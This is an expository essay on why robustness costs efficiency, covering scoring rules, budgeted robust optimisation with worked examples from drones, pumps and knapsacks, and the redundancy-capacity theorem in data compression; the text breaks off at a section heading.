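# The cost of robustness: why it grows with the range of conditions a system must survive, and where it trades off against efficiency

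## What robustness, breadth and efficiency mean

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working acceptably across a stated set of conditions. Engineers apply the word to a bridge that stands in a storm, statisticians to an estimate that stays accurate despite a few bad readings, and biologists to an animal that finds food in a hard winter. Robust systems usually give something up in exchange. *Robustness in a Variable Environment* (Gluck, McNamara and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an aircraft with a second hydraulic system. The aircraft can keep flying if the first system fails, but it carries the extra weight on every flight, which makes it less manoeuvrable. How much does a system lose in its ordinary conditions for each further condition it must survive, and why is that loss large for some systems and close to zero for others?

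A design is what the designer fixes in advance, and a condition is a circumstance the system meets afterwards. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on wireless systems, uses the example of a radar. The transmit power is part of the design, the spot where a crew installs the radar is the condition, and the error in locating a target measures performance. The nominal condition is the one the designer expects or the one the system meets most often, which here is the spot marked on the plan. The uncertainty set is the exact list or region of conditions for which the designer guarantees that the radar will work, such as every spot within five metres of the mark.

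Wang and colleagues write h(x, ξ) for the error of design x in condition ξ, and Ξ for the uncertainty set. They call a design robust if its error stays below some tolerance t for every ξ in Ξ, and if a small change in ξ produces only a small change in the error. Meeting both requirements does not make a design good. They compare a robust strategy to a driver who keeps to one low speed however thick the fog is. This is safe, but it makes the driver late on a clear morning.

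Efficiency is how much useful output a system gives for its resources in the nominal condition. A van that burns six litres per 100 km on a dry motorway is efficient in this sense, however much it burns in snow. Cook's short blog post *Efficiency vs. Robustness* similarly describes efficient things as performing optimally in ideal circumstances and robust things as performing pretty well in worse ones. One reader objected that the dictionary sense of efficiency isn't tied to ideal circumstances, which is true, since a generator has an efficiency in a heatwave too. The narrower sense is still more useful because it keeps efficiency distinct from robustness.

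The price of robustness is the nominal performance a designer gives up, or the extra cost a designer takes on, for protection against other conditions. Another reader of Cook's post gave an example from statistics. The t-test, which checks whether an average differs from some value, works best on data that follow a bell curve. The sign test uses only whether each observation lies above or below that value, not how far, so one absurd reading barely affects it. On bell-curve data the sign test has 2/π of the efficiency of the t-test, or about 64%, so a researcher needs roughly 100 observations to learn what the t-test would show with 64. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by the ranks of their observations, also resists absurd readings, and its corresponding efficiency is 3/π, about 95%. Cook's view, based on experience rather than measurement, is that robust strategies often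 give up little while efficient ones can fail spectacularly. The Mann–Whitney test does give up little, about 5%, but the sign test, which also counts as robust, gives up about 36%.

In design terms, the t-test is a specialist, tuned to one or a few conditions, and the other two tests are generalists, meant to work under many.

### Neighbouring terms

Four other words are often used in place of robustness, though each has a different meaning. Reliability is a low rate of failure under stated conditions. A lift that breaks down once in ten years under its rated load is reliable, but that record is no evidence of how it would perform under double the load. Resilience is recovery after failure. A power grid that goes dark in a storm and comes back within the hour is resilient, but it was not robust to the storm. Flexibility is the ability to be changed, as when a fitter can re-equip a machine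 tool for a new part in an afternoon. Generality is usefulness in many tasks. A pocket knife with a saw and a corkscrew is general, whereas a single blade that cuts wet rope as well as dry is robust.

These terms overlap in practice. Flexibility can make a system robust, since a system that senses which conditions it is in and adjusts can perform well in all of them, but it needs sensing and extra machinery and sometimes misreads the conditions. Official definitions also differ. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines reliability as performance under given conditions for a given period, and robustness as steady performance "under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC, the partnership of the two main international standards bodies, counts robustness as one part of reliability in its quality model for AI. NIST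 also treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as one idea, but Wang and colleagues distinguish them. In their usage, a machine-learning model generalises if it does as well on fresh data from the same source as it did on its training sample, and it is robust only if it also performs well when the source itself changes, which engineers call a distribution shift.

NIST's definition goes further than most by including robustness to uses that nobody anticipated. No team can test for such uses, though it is reasonable to hope that a system will survive them. A checkable claim of robustness must state the conditions it covers. For a finished product, these usually appear as its operating envelope, the limits outside which the maker promises nothing. Residual risk is the chance of failure that remains once the designer's chosen protection is in place.

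### Four kinds of cost

The most visible way to pay for robustness is with lower performance in the nominal condition, like the slow driver's on the clear morning.

To make a system robust, designers also add resources that mostly sit idle. A hospital keeps a standby generator, and bridge builders add a safety margin for stresses that may never come. Gluck and colleagues point out that the human liver has far more capacity than daily upkeep requires, so natural selection has evidently produced spare capacity too.

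Added complexity is itself a drawback of robustness, because every protective part can also fail. A standby pump needs a valve to switch over to it, and that valve can stick while the main pump is working well. Similarly, a check for bad input adds code to a program, and that code may contain a bug.

Finally, robust systems take work to design and test. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers have to study which uncertainty set to use for each new problem, and finding the design with the best worst case is usually computationally harder than finding the best design for one expected condition. Testing can be laborious even in simulation. *Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, compares 11 flood-protection plans for a hypothetical Dutch river over 3,000 scenarios of climate, land use and dike strength, which produces 33,000 results for each kind of harm tracked.

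One safeguard can involve several of these costs at once, and engineers can often trade one for another. The backup hydraulics add parts and weight, and the weight reduces manoeuvrability. A stronger engine might restore the manoeuvrability but burn more fuel. Wang and colleagues also count a forgone benefit, since a team that settles for one fixed design gives up an adaptive one, which would generally do better wherever fresh information about the conditions is available.

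Studies often measure only one of the four. McPhail and colleagues score the river plans on flood damage and casualties but leave out what the plans cost, on the grounds that cost hardly varied between scenarios. That was sensible for comparing scoring methods, but readers can't tell from the scores whether the most robust plan was also the most expensive. The same caution applies to any finding that robustness required almost no sacrifice. A machine-learning team that reports no loss of accuracy may have used ten times as much computing, and an engineer who reports no added weight may have spent two more years on tests.

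### Three ways to score a design over many conditions

A system's performance can be drawn as a curve across the range of conditions it meets. In an example from Gluck and colleagues, a car engine runs worse in extreme heat and extreme cold, and the old air-cooled Volkswagen engine sold partly because it started more reliably in the cold than its water-cooled rivals. To say which of two engines is more robust, we have to reduce each curve to a single number.

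Expected performance is a design's average score over the conditions, weighted by how likely each one is, or equally if the probabilities are unknown. Worst-case performance is its lowest score in the uncertainty set. A design's regret in a condition is how far it scores below the best design for that condition, and its worst-case regret is the largest such gap in the set.

These rules can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of designs. For example, we could compare two imaginary delivery drones, one light and one heavy, by the number of parcels each delivers per day.

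| | Calm | Breeze | Gale | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light drone | 100 | 70 | 20 | 63 | 20 | 30 |
| Heavy drone | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| Best design for that weather | 100 | 75 | 50 | | | |

If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the light drone has the better average. The heavy drone has the better worst case, 50 parcels against 20. The light drone also does better on regret, because it delivers at most 30 fewer parcels a day than the ideal machine for the weather, in a gale, while the heavy drone delivers 40 fewer on every calm day. Regret includes the deliveries missed in good weather, which the worst-case rule leaves out.

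Each rule also has a weakness. The average depends on the odds. At a windy site with gales on half of all days, breezes on 30% and calm on 20%, the heavy drone averages 53.5 parcels and the light one 51, so the order flips although neither machine has changed. Regret depends on which other designs are available. If a new drone could deliver 70 parcels in a gale but was useless otherwise, the light drone's largest regret would jump to 50 while the heavy one's stayed at 40. The order would flip again, even though neither owner would buy the new drone. The worst case depends on neither the odds nor the other designs, but it depends entirely on which extreme conditions the uncertainty set includes. Adding a hurricane that grounds both drones makes the two designs tie at zero.

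The best rule for a problem depends largely on how much harm failure does. McPhail and colleagues recommend a cautious rule where failure is severe, as when a city runs out of water, and a regret-based rule where planners also fear spending too much on infrastructure they will not need. For restoring a stream, where a bad outcome does less harm, an average may be enough. Gluck and colleagues draw a similar distinction in biology. In their example, a bird lays either one egg or two, and the larger brood makes more noise, which attracts predators. With a predator nearby, one egg gives 0.9 surviving offspring on average and two eggs give 0.2. With no predator, one egg gives 1 and two give 2. If predators turn up half the time, two eggs average 1.1 survivors and one egg averages 0.95, so natural selection favours laying two, the more fragile strategy.

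The average number of descendants is a poor measure of an annual plant's long-term success. A plant whose seeds all sprout at the first chance leaves the most descendants on average, but a single bad year kills them all. Because descendants multiply from year to year, one year with no survivors ends the line, so selection favours plants that keep some seed dormant. Much the same is true of a machine that its owner cannot replace after one failure.

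How often the rules disagree varies widely between design problems. McPhail and colleagues scored 72 plans for southern Adelaide's water supply over 125 scenarios, then checked how often two rules ranked a pair of plans in the same order. The worst-case rule and the equal-weights average agreed on 41% of pairs, less than the 50% expected by chance. The worst-case rule and worst-case regret agreed on 46%. In four other tests, two on the management of Lake Como in Italy and two on the hypothetical river, the same rules agreed on 89% to 100% of pairs. If one plan beats another in every scenario, all three rules rank the two alike. The rankings can differ only when each plan is better in some scenarios. An engineer cannot tell which case applies without plotting the curves.

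### Why breadth has no single measure

Breadth is the size and variety of the set of conditions a system must survive. People measure it in at least three ways, which can give opposite results.

The simplest measure of breadth is the number of conditions, but that number largely reflects how finely the analysts divided the possibilities. Doubling the number of steps between low and high river flow, for example, would add scenarios without adding any new kind of flood. By this measure, the Dutch river problem, with 3,000 scenarios, is more than a hundred times as broad as the Lake Como problem, with 28.

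Another measure is the size of the largest disturbance. A mast that must stand in winds of 40 metres per second faces a broader set of conditions than one built for 20. This works well when the disturbance has one obvious scale, but often it has several. Suppose one range sensor is right 99 times in 100 and wildly wrong once, while another always reads one centimetre too far. Statisticians can measure the share of readings that has changed (the total variation distance), which is 1% for the erratic sensor and 100% for the biased one. They can also measure how far the readings have moved on average (the Wasserstein distance), which is one centimetre for the biased sensor but has no upper limit for the erratic one, since its rare bad reading can be off by any amount. Wang and colleagues use this contrast to explain why an uncertainty set built for outliers does not suit small errors in every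 reading. They know of no general rule for choosing the measure or the size of the set. If the set is too large, the design is too conservative, and if it is too small, the design has little protection.

Breadth can also mean how much the best designs for the various conditions differ. At Lake Como, operators who expect floods want the water as low as possible, and operators who expect a dry summer want the lake full by June or July. Those two conditions alone pull the release schedule in opposite directions, whereas a thousand kinds of summer that all called for the same schedule would cost the operators nothing. One way to put a number on this is to ask for the smallest worst-case regret that any single design can reach:

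min over x of max over ξ in Ξ of [h(x, ξ) − h(x*(ξ), ξ)],

where h is again an error or a cost, and x*(ξ) is the best design for condition ξ. The result is zero if one design is best everywhere, however many conditions the set contains and however violent they are.

Of the three measures, this one is closest to the price of robustness, because it is itself a loss that no single fixed design can avoid. It is also by far the hardest to obtain, because a team has to find the best design for every condition before calculating it. A count or a maximum wind speed can go straight into the specification.

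## How the price rises as conditions are added

The basic argument that robustness costs more as breadth grows has three steps.

1. A design that survives a larger set of conditions must meet every requirement of the smaller set and some new ones, so extra conditions can only shrink the set of acceptable designs.
2. Some added condition rules out the design that was best before.
3. The best remaining design is therefore worse in the nominal condition.

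Step 1 is true by logic alone. Every car that starts at both −20°C and 40°C also starts at −20°C, but the reverse doesn't hold. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) gives a formal version for problems in which a single number τ sets how far the true parameters may stray from their estimates. Every design that is feasible at a larger τ is also feasible at a smaller one, so the lowest achievable cost can't fall as τ grows. Step 3 follows from step 2 unless two designs had tied for best. Step 2 can fail, because it depends on which designs exist.

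Similar reasoning applies to guaranteed performance. Write f(x, u) for the performance of design x in condition u, and U for the uncertainty set. The best available guarantee is

V(U) = max over x of min over u in U of f(x, u).

The inner minimum is a design's worst case, and the outer maximum is the best worst case any design achieves. Suppose U′ contains every condition in U and some others. No design can have a better worst case over U′ than over U, because its worst condition in U is also in U′. This is true of every design, so V(U′) ≤ V(U). Machine-learning teams use a version of this formula in adversarial training, where the conditions are small changes that an attacker makes to an input.

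Suppose a water company gives each of three pumps separate scores out of 10 for clean water, silty water and salt water. It expects to pump clean water.

| | Clean | Silty | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Pump B | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Pump C | 6 | 6 | 5 |

If the company needs a pump for clean water only, it buys A, which scores 10. If the pump must also handle silt, A's worst score is 2 and B's is 7, so the company buys B. If it must handle salt water as well, the company buys C, which has the highest worst score, 5. As the conditions are added, the guaranteed score falls from 10 to 7 to 5. Nominal performance, the score on clean water, falls from 10 to 8 to 6, a total loss of 4 points.

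The guarantee can never rise as the list grows, but the price can fall. Suppose C scored 9 on clean water instead of 6. The company would still choose B for clean and silty water, because B's worst score of 7 beats C's worst of 6. It would still switch to C when salt water was added, but its clean-water score would then rise from 8 to 9. This can't happen if the company sets a pass mark of 5 in every condition and buys the best clean-water pump that passes, because a longer list then only removes candidates, as in step 1.

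If pump D, which scores 9 on everything, is added to the original table, the company gives up one point on clean water when it adds silt and nothing more when it adds salt. The total loss from covering all three conditions drops from 4 points to 1. Step 2 holds for silt, by a small margin, and fails for salt. The argument is valid with or without pump D, so it shows which way the loss moves as conditions are added, but not how large it is.

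In practice, many added conditions rule out no additional designs. Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, designed a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. They were unsure of the load, the feed's composition and how the two liquids would interact, so they required the column to work in 28 scenarios. Only four of the 28 were ever the worst case for running cost, purity or equipment limits, so the other 24 added nothing to the cost of the design.

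Schwientek and colleagues measured the price of robustness as the extra cost of running a robust column in the nominal scenario, compared with a column designed only for that scenario and costing about as much to build. Cheap robust columns cost more to run, and the cheapest one cost about 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal column. The most expensive robust columns had no extra running cost, because operators could adjust the heating and the flow of liquid back into the column until it ran as cheaply as the nominal design. When they fixed those settings in advance, the lowest worst-case running cost rose by about a third.

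### From full protection to a budget

Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics that looks for the best design among those that work in every condition of an uncertainty set. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, write the general problem as

minimise f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every uᵢ in Uᵢ,

where f₀ is the cost, each fᵢ is a requirement such as a weight limit, and uᵢ stands for the uncertain quantities in that requirement.

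The earliest method, which Allen Soyster published in 1973, gives full protection. Take a cargo plane with a weight limit b. Crate j has a labelled weight aⱼ, but its true weight may differ from the label by up to dⱼ in either direction, and xⱼ is 1 if the crate goes on board and 0 if it stays behind. The ordinary constraint is that the sum of aⱼxⱼ must not exceed b. Soyster's version is

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b,

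so the plane stays within its limit even if every crate on board is as heavy as it could possibly be. That is very safe, but it reserves capacity for an absurd coincidence. If 200 crates are each as likely to be over the label as under it, independently of one another, the chance that all of them are over is 1 in 2²⁰⁰.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), replaced full protection with a budget. The designer picks a number Γ (gamma) between 0 and n, where n is the number of uncertain coefficients in the constraint. The design must then work whenever at most Γ of those coefficients go wrong, whichever ones they are. The constraint becomes

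Σ aⱼxⱼ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b,

where the protection term β(x, Γ) is the largest total of dⱼ|xⱼ| that any Γ coefficients can produce. Suppose four crates are on board and could be overweight by 5, 4, 3 and 1 kg. With Γ = 1 the loader reserves 5 kg, with Γ = 2 it is 9 kg, and with Γ = 4 it is the full 13 kg that Soyster's method would reserve. Fractions are allowed too, so Γ = 2.5 reserves 9 kg plus half of the third overrun, or 10.5 kg.

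A linear problem stays linear under this method, even though the worst Γ crates depend on which crates the loader chooses. Bertsimas and Sim used linear-programming duality, a standard way of rewriting a maximum as a minimum, to turn the protection term into ordinary linear constraints. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026) describes a similar advantage for choosing items or routes whose costs are uncertain. With a budget, a solver can split the robust problem into roughly as many ordinary problems as there are uncertain costs. If the uncertainty set is an arbitrary list of scenarios, every non-trivial problem of this kind becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases quickly. The shape of the set therefore affects design effort as well as performance.

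If no more than Γ coefficients go wrong, the constraint certainly holds. If more do, it will probably still hold, because some errors will be in the helpful direction. Bertsimas and Sim proved that the chance of violation is at most

exp(−Γ²/2n),

provided the errors are independent and symmetric around the nominal values. To see why, write each error as ηⱼdⱼ, with ηⱼ between −1 and 1. Violation requires a weighted sum of the ηⱼ to reach Γ, with every weight between 0 and 1. For any positive θ, the chance of this is at most e^(−θΓ) times the average value of e raised to θ times that sum. Independence lets us write the average as a product of n factors, and symmetry keeps each factor below e^(θ²/2). The chance is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ), and choosing θ = Γ/n gives the formula.

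They also proved a tighter bound, which has a more complicated formula but allows smaller budgets. To keep the chance of violation under 1%, a designer needs the following budgets.

| Uncertain coefficients | Budget Γ | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 100 | about 24 | 24% |
| 200 | about 34 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

The simple formula would ask for about 30 of 100, 43 of 200 and 136 of 2,000, so it shows the same pattern.

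### What the budget costs in two problems

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which a loader chooses the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's true weight could differ from its nominal weight by up to 10%. With no allowance for this variation, the best load was worth 5,592, but a load packed to the limit has about an even chance of being too heavy.

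| Γ | Bound on the chance of overload | Best value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| 82.0 | 5 in a billion | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 104.7 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5,364 | 4.08% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Setting Γ = 36.8 gives up 1.54% of the value and cuts the risk of overload from about one in two to less than one in 170. Full protection removes the remaining risk but gives up more than three times as much value, an additional loss of nearly 4%.

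Bertsimas and Sim's other test, on PILOT4, a linear program from a public library of test problems, gave a much less favourable result. Full protection worsened the optimal value by about 7%, and relaxing the protection recovered little of that loss unless the designer accepted an unrealistically high chance of violating a constraint. They attribute this to the small number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint.

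### Why independent errors are cheap to cover

Independent errors partly cancel. If n errors are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, their sum has a standard deviation of √n, so a hundred times as many errors produce a typical total only ten times as large. The reserve a designer needs grows at about the same rate. The worst possible total is n, so the reserve shrinks as a share of it, roughly as 1/√n. This is why a reserve of 105 is enough when the worst possible total is 2,000.

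With only five uncertain coefficients, the errors tend to cancel little. Five errors of ±1 all go the wrong way about 3% of the time, so a designer who wants a risk below 1% has to protect against all five going wrong together. Many of PILOT4's constraints have more than five uncertain coefficients, but still far fewer than the knapsack.

Shared causes are a more serious problem, because they can make a long list of uncertainties behave like a short one. Suppose a warehouse weighed all 2,000 crates on the same faulty scale. The errors would all be in the same direction, and any budget below 2,000 could leave a 50% chance of overload. Even with a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of errors, the standard deviation of the sum is about 634 rather than 45. If the sum is roughly bell-shaped, keeping the risk to 1% requires a budget of about 1,475, or 74% of the coefficients.

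Bertsimas and Sim also give a version for shared causes, in which Γ counts independent sources of error instead of coefficients. This restores the guarantee, but it doesn't make the loss of efficiency small again. If three suppliers' scales account for all the errors in 2,000 weights, the designer has only three uncertain terms and should expect to need full protection against all three. The loss therefore depends on the number of independent sources of error, which is often hard to know in advance. For example, prices that look independent in ordinary months may all fall together in a crisis.

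A portfolio example from Bertsimas and colleagues is consistent with this. They spread an investor's money over ten indices of shares and bonds, using 300 months of past returns, and compared three shapes of uncertainty set with an exact method that assumed the historical distribution was correct. On the historical returns, the budget set was usually the most conservative. An ellipsoidal set, which takes account of how the returns move together, came close to the exact method. The exact method's largest advantage over it was a 2–3% reduction in the chance of losing money. A budget set benefits from having many independent errors, but this example had only ten assets, several of which probably respond to the same economic news.

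They then altered every past return at random by up to 1%. The exact method's chance of loss rose by as much as 5–6%, while the budget set's results hardly changed, even with alterations of 5%. The budget set's caution therefore protected against errors in the data. The robust methods were also much faster to compute. Bertsimas and colleagues solved 600 robust problems in under ten minutes, but eight runs of the exact method took about 5.2 hours.

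### Whether the price accelerates

In the knapsack results, each further step in protection loses slightly less value than the one before, although we might expect it to lose more because the easy precautions come first. As Γ rises from 14.1 to 104.7 in nearly equal steps of about 22.6, the value lost at each step is 51, then 50, 48 and 44. Over the last 95 units of Γ, the total loss is only 81.

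Two effects work in opposite directions. The protection term counts the largest possible overruns first, as in the example of 5, 4, 3 and 1 kg, so each additional unit of Γ reserves less weight than the last. Once Γ passes the number of items in the load, further increases reserve no more weight. But the loader drops the least valuable cargo first, so each kilogram of lost capacity should remove more value than the previous one. The first effect was a little stronger in this knapsack, but the second could easily be stronger in a problem with equal overruns and cargo of very unequal value.

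A more general result holds when the costs themselves are uncertain. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) use γ for the size of the uncertainty set. If each decision's worst-case cost is concave in γ, meaning it rises by no more at each equal step than at the step before, then the lowest achievable worst-case cost is concave too. In the linear case, each decision's worst-case cost is a straight line in γ whose slope is the decision's exposure to error. The planner always chooses the lowest line, and so switches to lines with gentler slopes as γ grows.

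*Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) gives an example of such switching. Community choice aggregators are local public bodies in the United States that buy electricity for residents. As the study's planners allowed for more adverse market prices, the worst-case price adjustment in their plan rose to a peak. It then declined because the plan relied less and less on market trading. Protection still had a cost, mainly in lost opportunities to sell power. Plans that allowed for more adverse prices cost more under nominal conditions, but their costs rose proportionally less as uncertainty grew.

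The concavity result concerns guaranteed cost, whereas the price of robustness is a loss in the nominal condition, and the two can curve in opposite directions. Suppose insulating a fraction x of a building's pipes costs a landlord £4,000x², because the awkward pipes are left until last. A frost of severity s does £2,000 × s × (1 − x) of damage. The landlord minimises the total cost in the worst frost up to severity s by insulating a fraction s/4 of the pipes.

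| Worst frost covered | Pipes insulated | Cost in a mild winter | Guaranteed maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | £0 | £0 |
| 1 | 25% | £250 | £1,750 |
| 2 | 50% | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| 3 | 75% | £2,250 | £3,750 |
| 4 | 100% | £4,000 | £4,000 |

The cost in a mild winter, which is the price of robustness, rises by £250, then £750, £1,250 and £1,750. The guaranteed maximum rises by the same amounts in reverse order. The first protection adds little to the mild-winter cost because the landlord starts from the best design for a mild winter, and a small move away from a smooth optimum costs very little. In the knapsack problem, the two curves are the same because only the items' weights are uncertain, so a load is worth the same whether or not its items turn out heavy.

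The shape of the curve also depends on how one measures the size of the set. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study sets of probability distributions that lie within a distance ε of a nominal one. For a common family of distances, the worst-case expected cost of a fixed decision rises roughly with √ε when ε is small. Increasing ε from 0 to 0.01 therefore raises that cost about as much as increasing it from 0.01 to 0.04. The same costs plotted against √ε would form a nearly straight line. A claim that the price accelerates is incomplete unless the writer states which cost is rising and what is on the horizontal axis.

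### Choosing the size of the set

Managers usually ask for a level of reliability rather than a value of Γ or ε, and the price of robustness often rises faster and faster as the required reliability increases. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, set the size of the uncertainty set from a forecasting model's past errors. In the simplest version, a grocer takes 99 past forecasts that weren't used to build the model, ranks their errors by size, and uses the 90th smallest as the radius of the set. If the next day is statistically like the others, demand will fall within that radius of the forecast at least 90% of the time. The grocer doesn't need to know how the model works.

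For problems in which only the objective is uncertain, and under some regularity conditions, they show that the cost of a little more reliability equals the decision's fragility divided by the local density of past errors. Fragility is the extra guaranteed cost per unit of radius. The density matters because the set has to expand until it contains the required share of errors, and large errors are rare. Suppose the grocer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 loaves. Raising reliability from 50% to 51% widens the radius by about 1.6 loaves, but raising it from 98% to 99% widens it by about 25. The second increase would cost more unless fragility had fallen by a factor of nearly 16. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the losses it would prevent.

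A set that fits the forecaster's errors well can sacrifice fairly little value. On a simple knapsack problem, Zhao and colleagues got 23% to 98% more value than two methods that build sets from groups of similar past cases, and came close to the value a planner got by trusting the forecast outright.

Gotoh and colleagues object to starting from a reliability level such as 95%, because it is set without regard to what the decision is for, and they see no reason to expect it to give good results on new data. For each size of set, they suggest plotting the expected cost under the nominal model and the worst-case sensitivity, which is how fast expected cost rises as the model starts to go wrong. For the family of distances above, this sensitivity is the standard deviation of the cost. For example, one stocking plan might cost £100 a day on average with a standard deviation of £40, while another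 costs £105 with a standard deviation of £15. Most planners would probably pay the extra £5. If the next £5 reduced the standard deviation by only £1, they would probably not pay it.

Both approaches need a reasonable nominal model or a record of representative errors. Kurtz and van Parys consider predictions that have neither, such as those of a neural network that is usually accurate but whose provable error bound is enormous. A set large enough to satisfy the bound gives a useless guarantee, while a set based on typical errors gives no guarantee when the network is badly wrong. Their method finds the best achievable guarantee for each of many set sizes, then looks for a single decision that stays close to all of them, with an allowed gap that can grow with the size of the error. In tests on randomly generated knapsack problems with 50 items, this gave a better balance between average and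 worst-case results on unseen data than the standard methods did.

They also show that planning for a set of conditions that looks small can mean planning for a much worse outcome. A company places a delivery hub, and customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. The company plans for customers' locations to differ from the forecast by an average of 2 km, which includes the case where one customer in 50 is 100 km away and the rest are exactly where the company expected. If the forecast put everyone at the hub, the average squared distance would rise from zero to 200 km². Average displacement is a poor measure of the size of the set when the outcome depends so heavily on a few extreme cases.

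Bertsimas and Sim's method takes the nominal values, the maximum deviations and Γ as given. According to Fairbrother and colleagues, more than 20 years of work on budget sets had produced no principled way of building them from data with a performance guarantee. Their method starts from a list of recorded cost scenarios and calculates α, the factor by which one must scale up the recorded scenarios to cover the budget set, and β, the factor by which one must scale up the budget set to cover the recorded scenarios. A design that is optimal for the budget set then costs, in the worst recorded scenario, at most αβ times the lowest achievable worst-case cost. In one of their examples α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the design's worst-case cost is at most 56% above the lowest achievable.

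This bound limits the loss from using a convenient set in place of the recorded conditions, but not the price of robustness itself. It is also pessimistic, because it has to hold for every problem with those uncertain costs. In 500 random data sets, each with 50 scenarios for ten costs, the designs were nearly optimal, and the bound was only weakly correlated with their actual performance. The bound became looser as the number of scenarios or costs grew, even where the designs remained good.

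Any of these methods may show that protection is expensive at every useful size. In that case, Gotoh and colleagues recommend changing the system. In their inventory example, a retailer who orders too much is left with unsold stock, so costs vary widely with demand. A contract that lets the retailer return unsold goods to the supplier directly reduces that variation and improves the trade-off between expected cost and sensitivity. Like pump D, the contract is an option that wasn't on the original list.

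## The price of not knowing which condition will hold

If the water company knew in advance whether clean, silty or salt water was coming, and could swap pumps in time, it would never have to settle for pump C. Part of the efficiency lost to robustness therefore comes from having to choose a design before knowing the condition. In data compression, information theorists can calculate this loss exactly.

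### What a code loses by serving several sources

A source is whatever produces the data, such as a sensor or a person typing. A compression code gives short codewords to common symbols and long ones to rare symbols. Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference*, set out the standard result. If symbol i has probability pᵢ, its ideal codeword has −log₂ pᵢ bits. The average length is then the source's entropy, Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), and no code can do better. If an engineer builds the code for probabilities qᵢ instead, the average length rises by

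D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This excess is the code's redundancy, which is its regret measured in bits.

Suppose a coastal weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and fog an eighth of the time each. A mountain station reports sun and cloud an eighth of the time each, rain a quarter of the time, and fog half the time. The receiver doesn't know which station will send the next report.

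| Code | Bits per report, coast | Bits per report, mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Built for the coast | 1.75 | 2.63 |
| Built for the mountain | 2.63 | 1.75 |
| Two bits for every symbol | 2 | 2 |
| Built for an equal blend of the two | 1.95 | 1.95 |

Each specialist code wastes 0.88 bits per report at the wrong station. The blended code wastes 0.20 bits per report at either station, which is the smallest worst-case waste any code can achieve here.

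### The redundancy-capacity theorem

Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko showed in 1979 how large this smallest worst-case waste is for any class of sources. Write P_θ for the probabilities of the data when the source is θ, and Q for the probabilities that the code assumes. The theorem is

min over Q of max over θ of D(P_θ‖Q) = C,

where C is the capacity of an imaginary communication channel. In an ordinary channel, a sender chooses an input, noise may alter it, and a receiver sees the output. Capacity is the largest average amount of information, in bits, that the output can give about the input. In the imaginary channel, the input is the identity of the source and the output is the data.

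The proof has five steps.

1. Suppose someone picks the source at random, choosing source θ with probability w_θ. A code's worst redundancy is at least as large as its average redundancy under these weights.
2. For given weights, the code with the lowest average redundancy is the one built for the blend M = Σ w_θ P_θ. Any other code Q adds a further D(M‖Q) to the average.
3. The blended code's average redundancy is Σ w_θ D(P_θ‖M). This is the mutual information between source and data, or how many bits the data reveal, on average, about which source produced them.
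4. Every code's worst redundancy is therefore at least this large, whatever the weights, so it is at least the largest value that any weights can give. That value is C.
5. A minimax theorem guarantees that some code does no worse than C. Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat (2008), in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets*, identify it as the code for the blend under the least favourable weights, the ones that make the data most informative about the source.

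For the two weather stations, equal weights are the least favourable, and C is 0.20 bits.

If eight instruments each use their own symbols, one symbol is enough to identify the instrument. The data carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits about which instrument sent them, and the best general code wastes 3 bits. An engineer can achieve this by starting each message, however long, with a three-bit label and then using that instrument's own code. If the eight instruments had identical statistics, the capacity would be zero and a single code would suit them all perfectly. Reeb and Wolf point out that the capacity is zero only in that case.

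The label works for any list of N sources, so the waste is never more than log₂ N bits. For a thousand sources, this limit is about 10 bits, and doubling the list raises it by one bit. The actual waste depends on how different the sources are. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes C as the "radius" of the family of sources, with the best general code at the centre. A new source inside that radius doesn't increase the worst-case waste. An example is a ninth sender that picks one of the eight instruments at random and relays its message.

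Neri Merhav and Meir Feder showed that a code designed for the worst source is also close to the best possible for most other sources, counting sources by the least favourable weights. No and Weissman (2013), in *Minimax Filtering Regret via Relations Between Information and Estimation*, extended both results from compression to recovering a signal from noise. In their version, if the smallest worst-case regret is 100 bits, every method has a regret of at least 90 bits except on sources whose combined weight is at most 0.27%. When C is large, then, no method can do much better than the smallest worst-case regret on nearly every source in the class.

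### Why the cost per symbol fades

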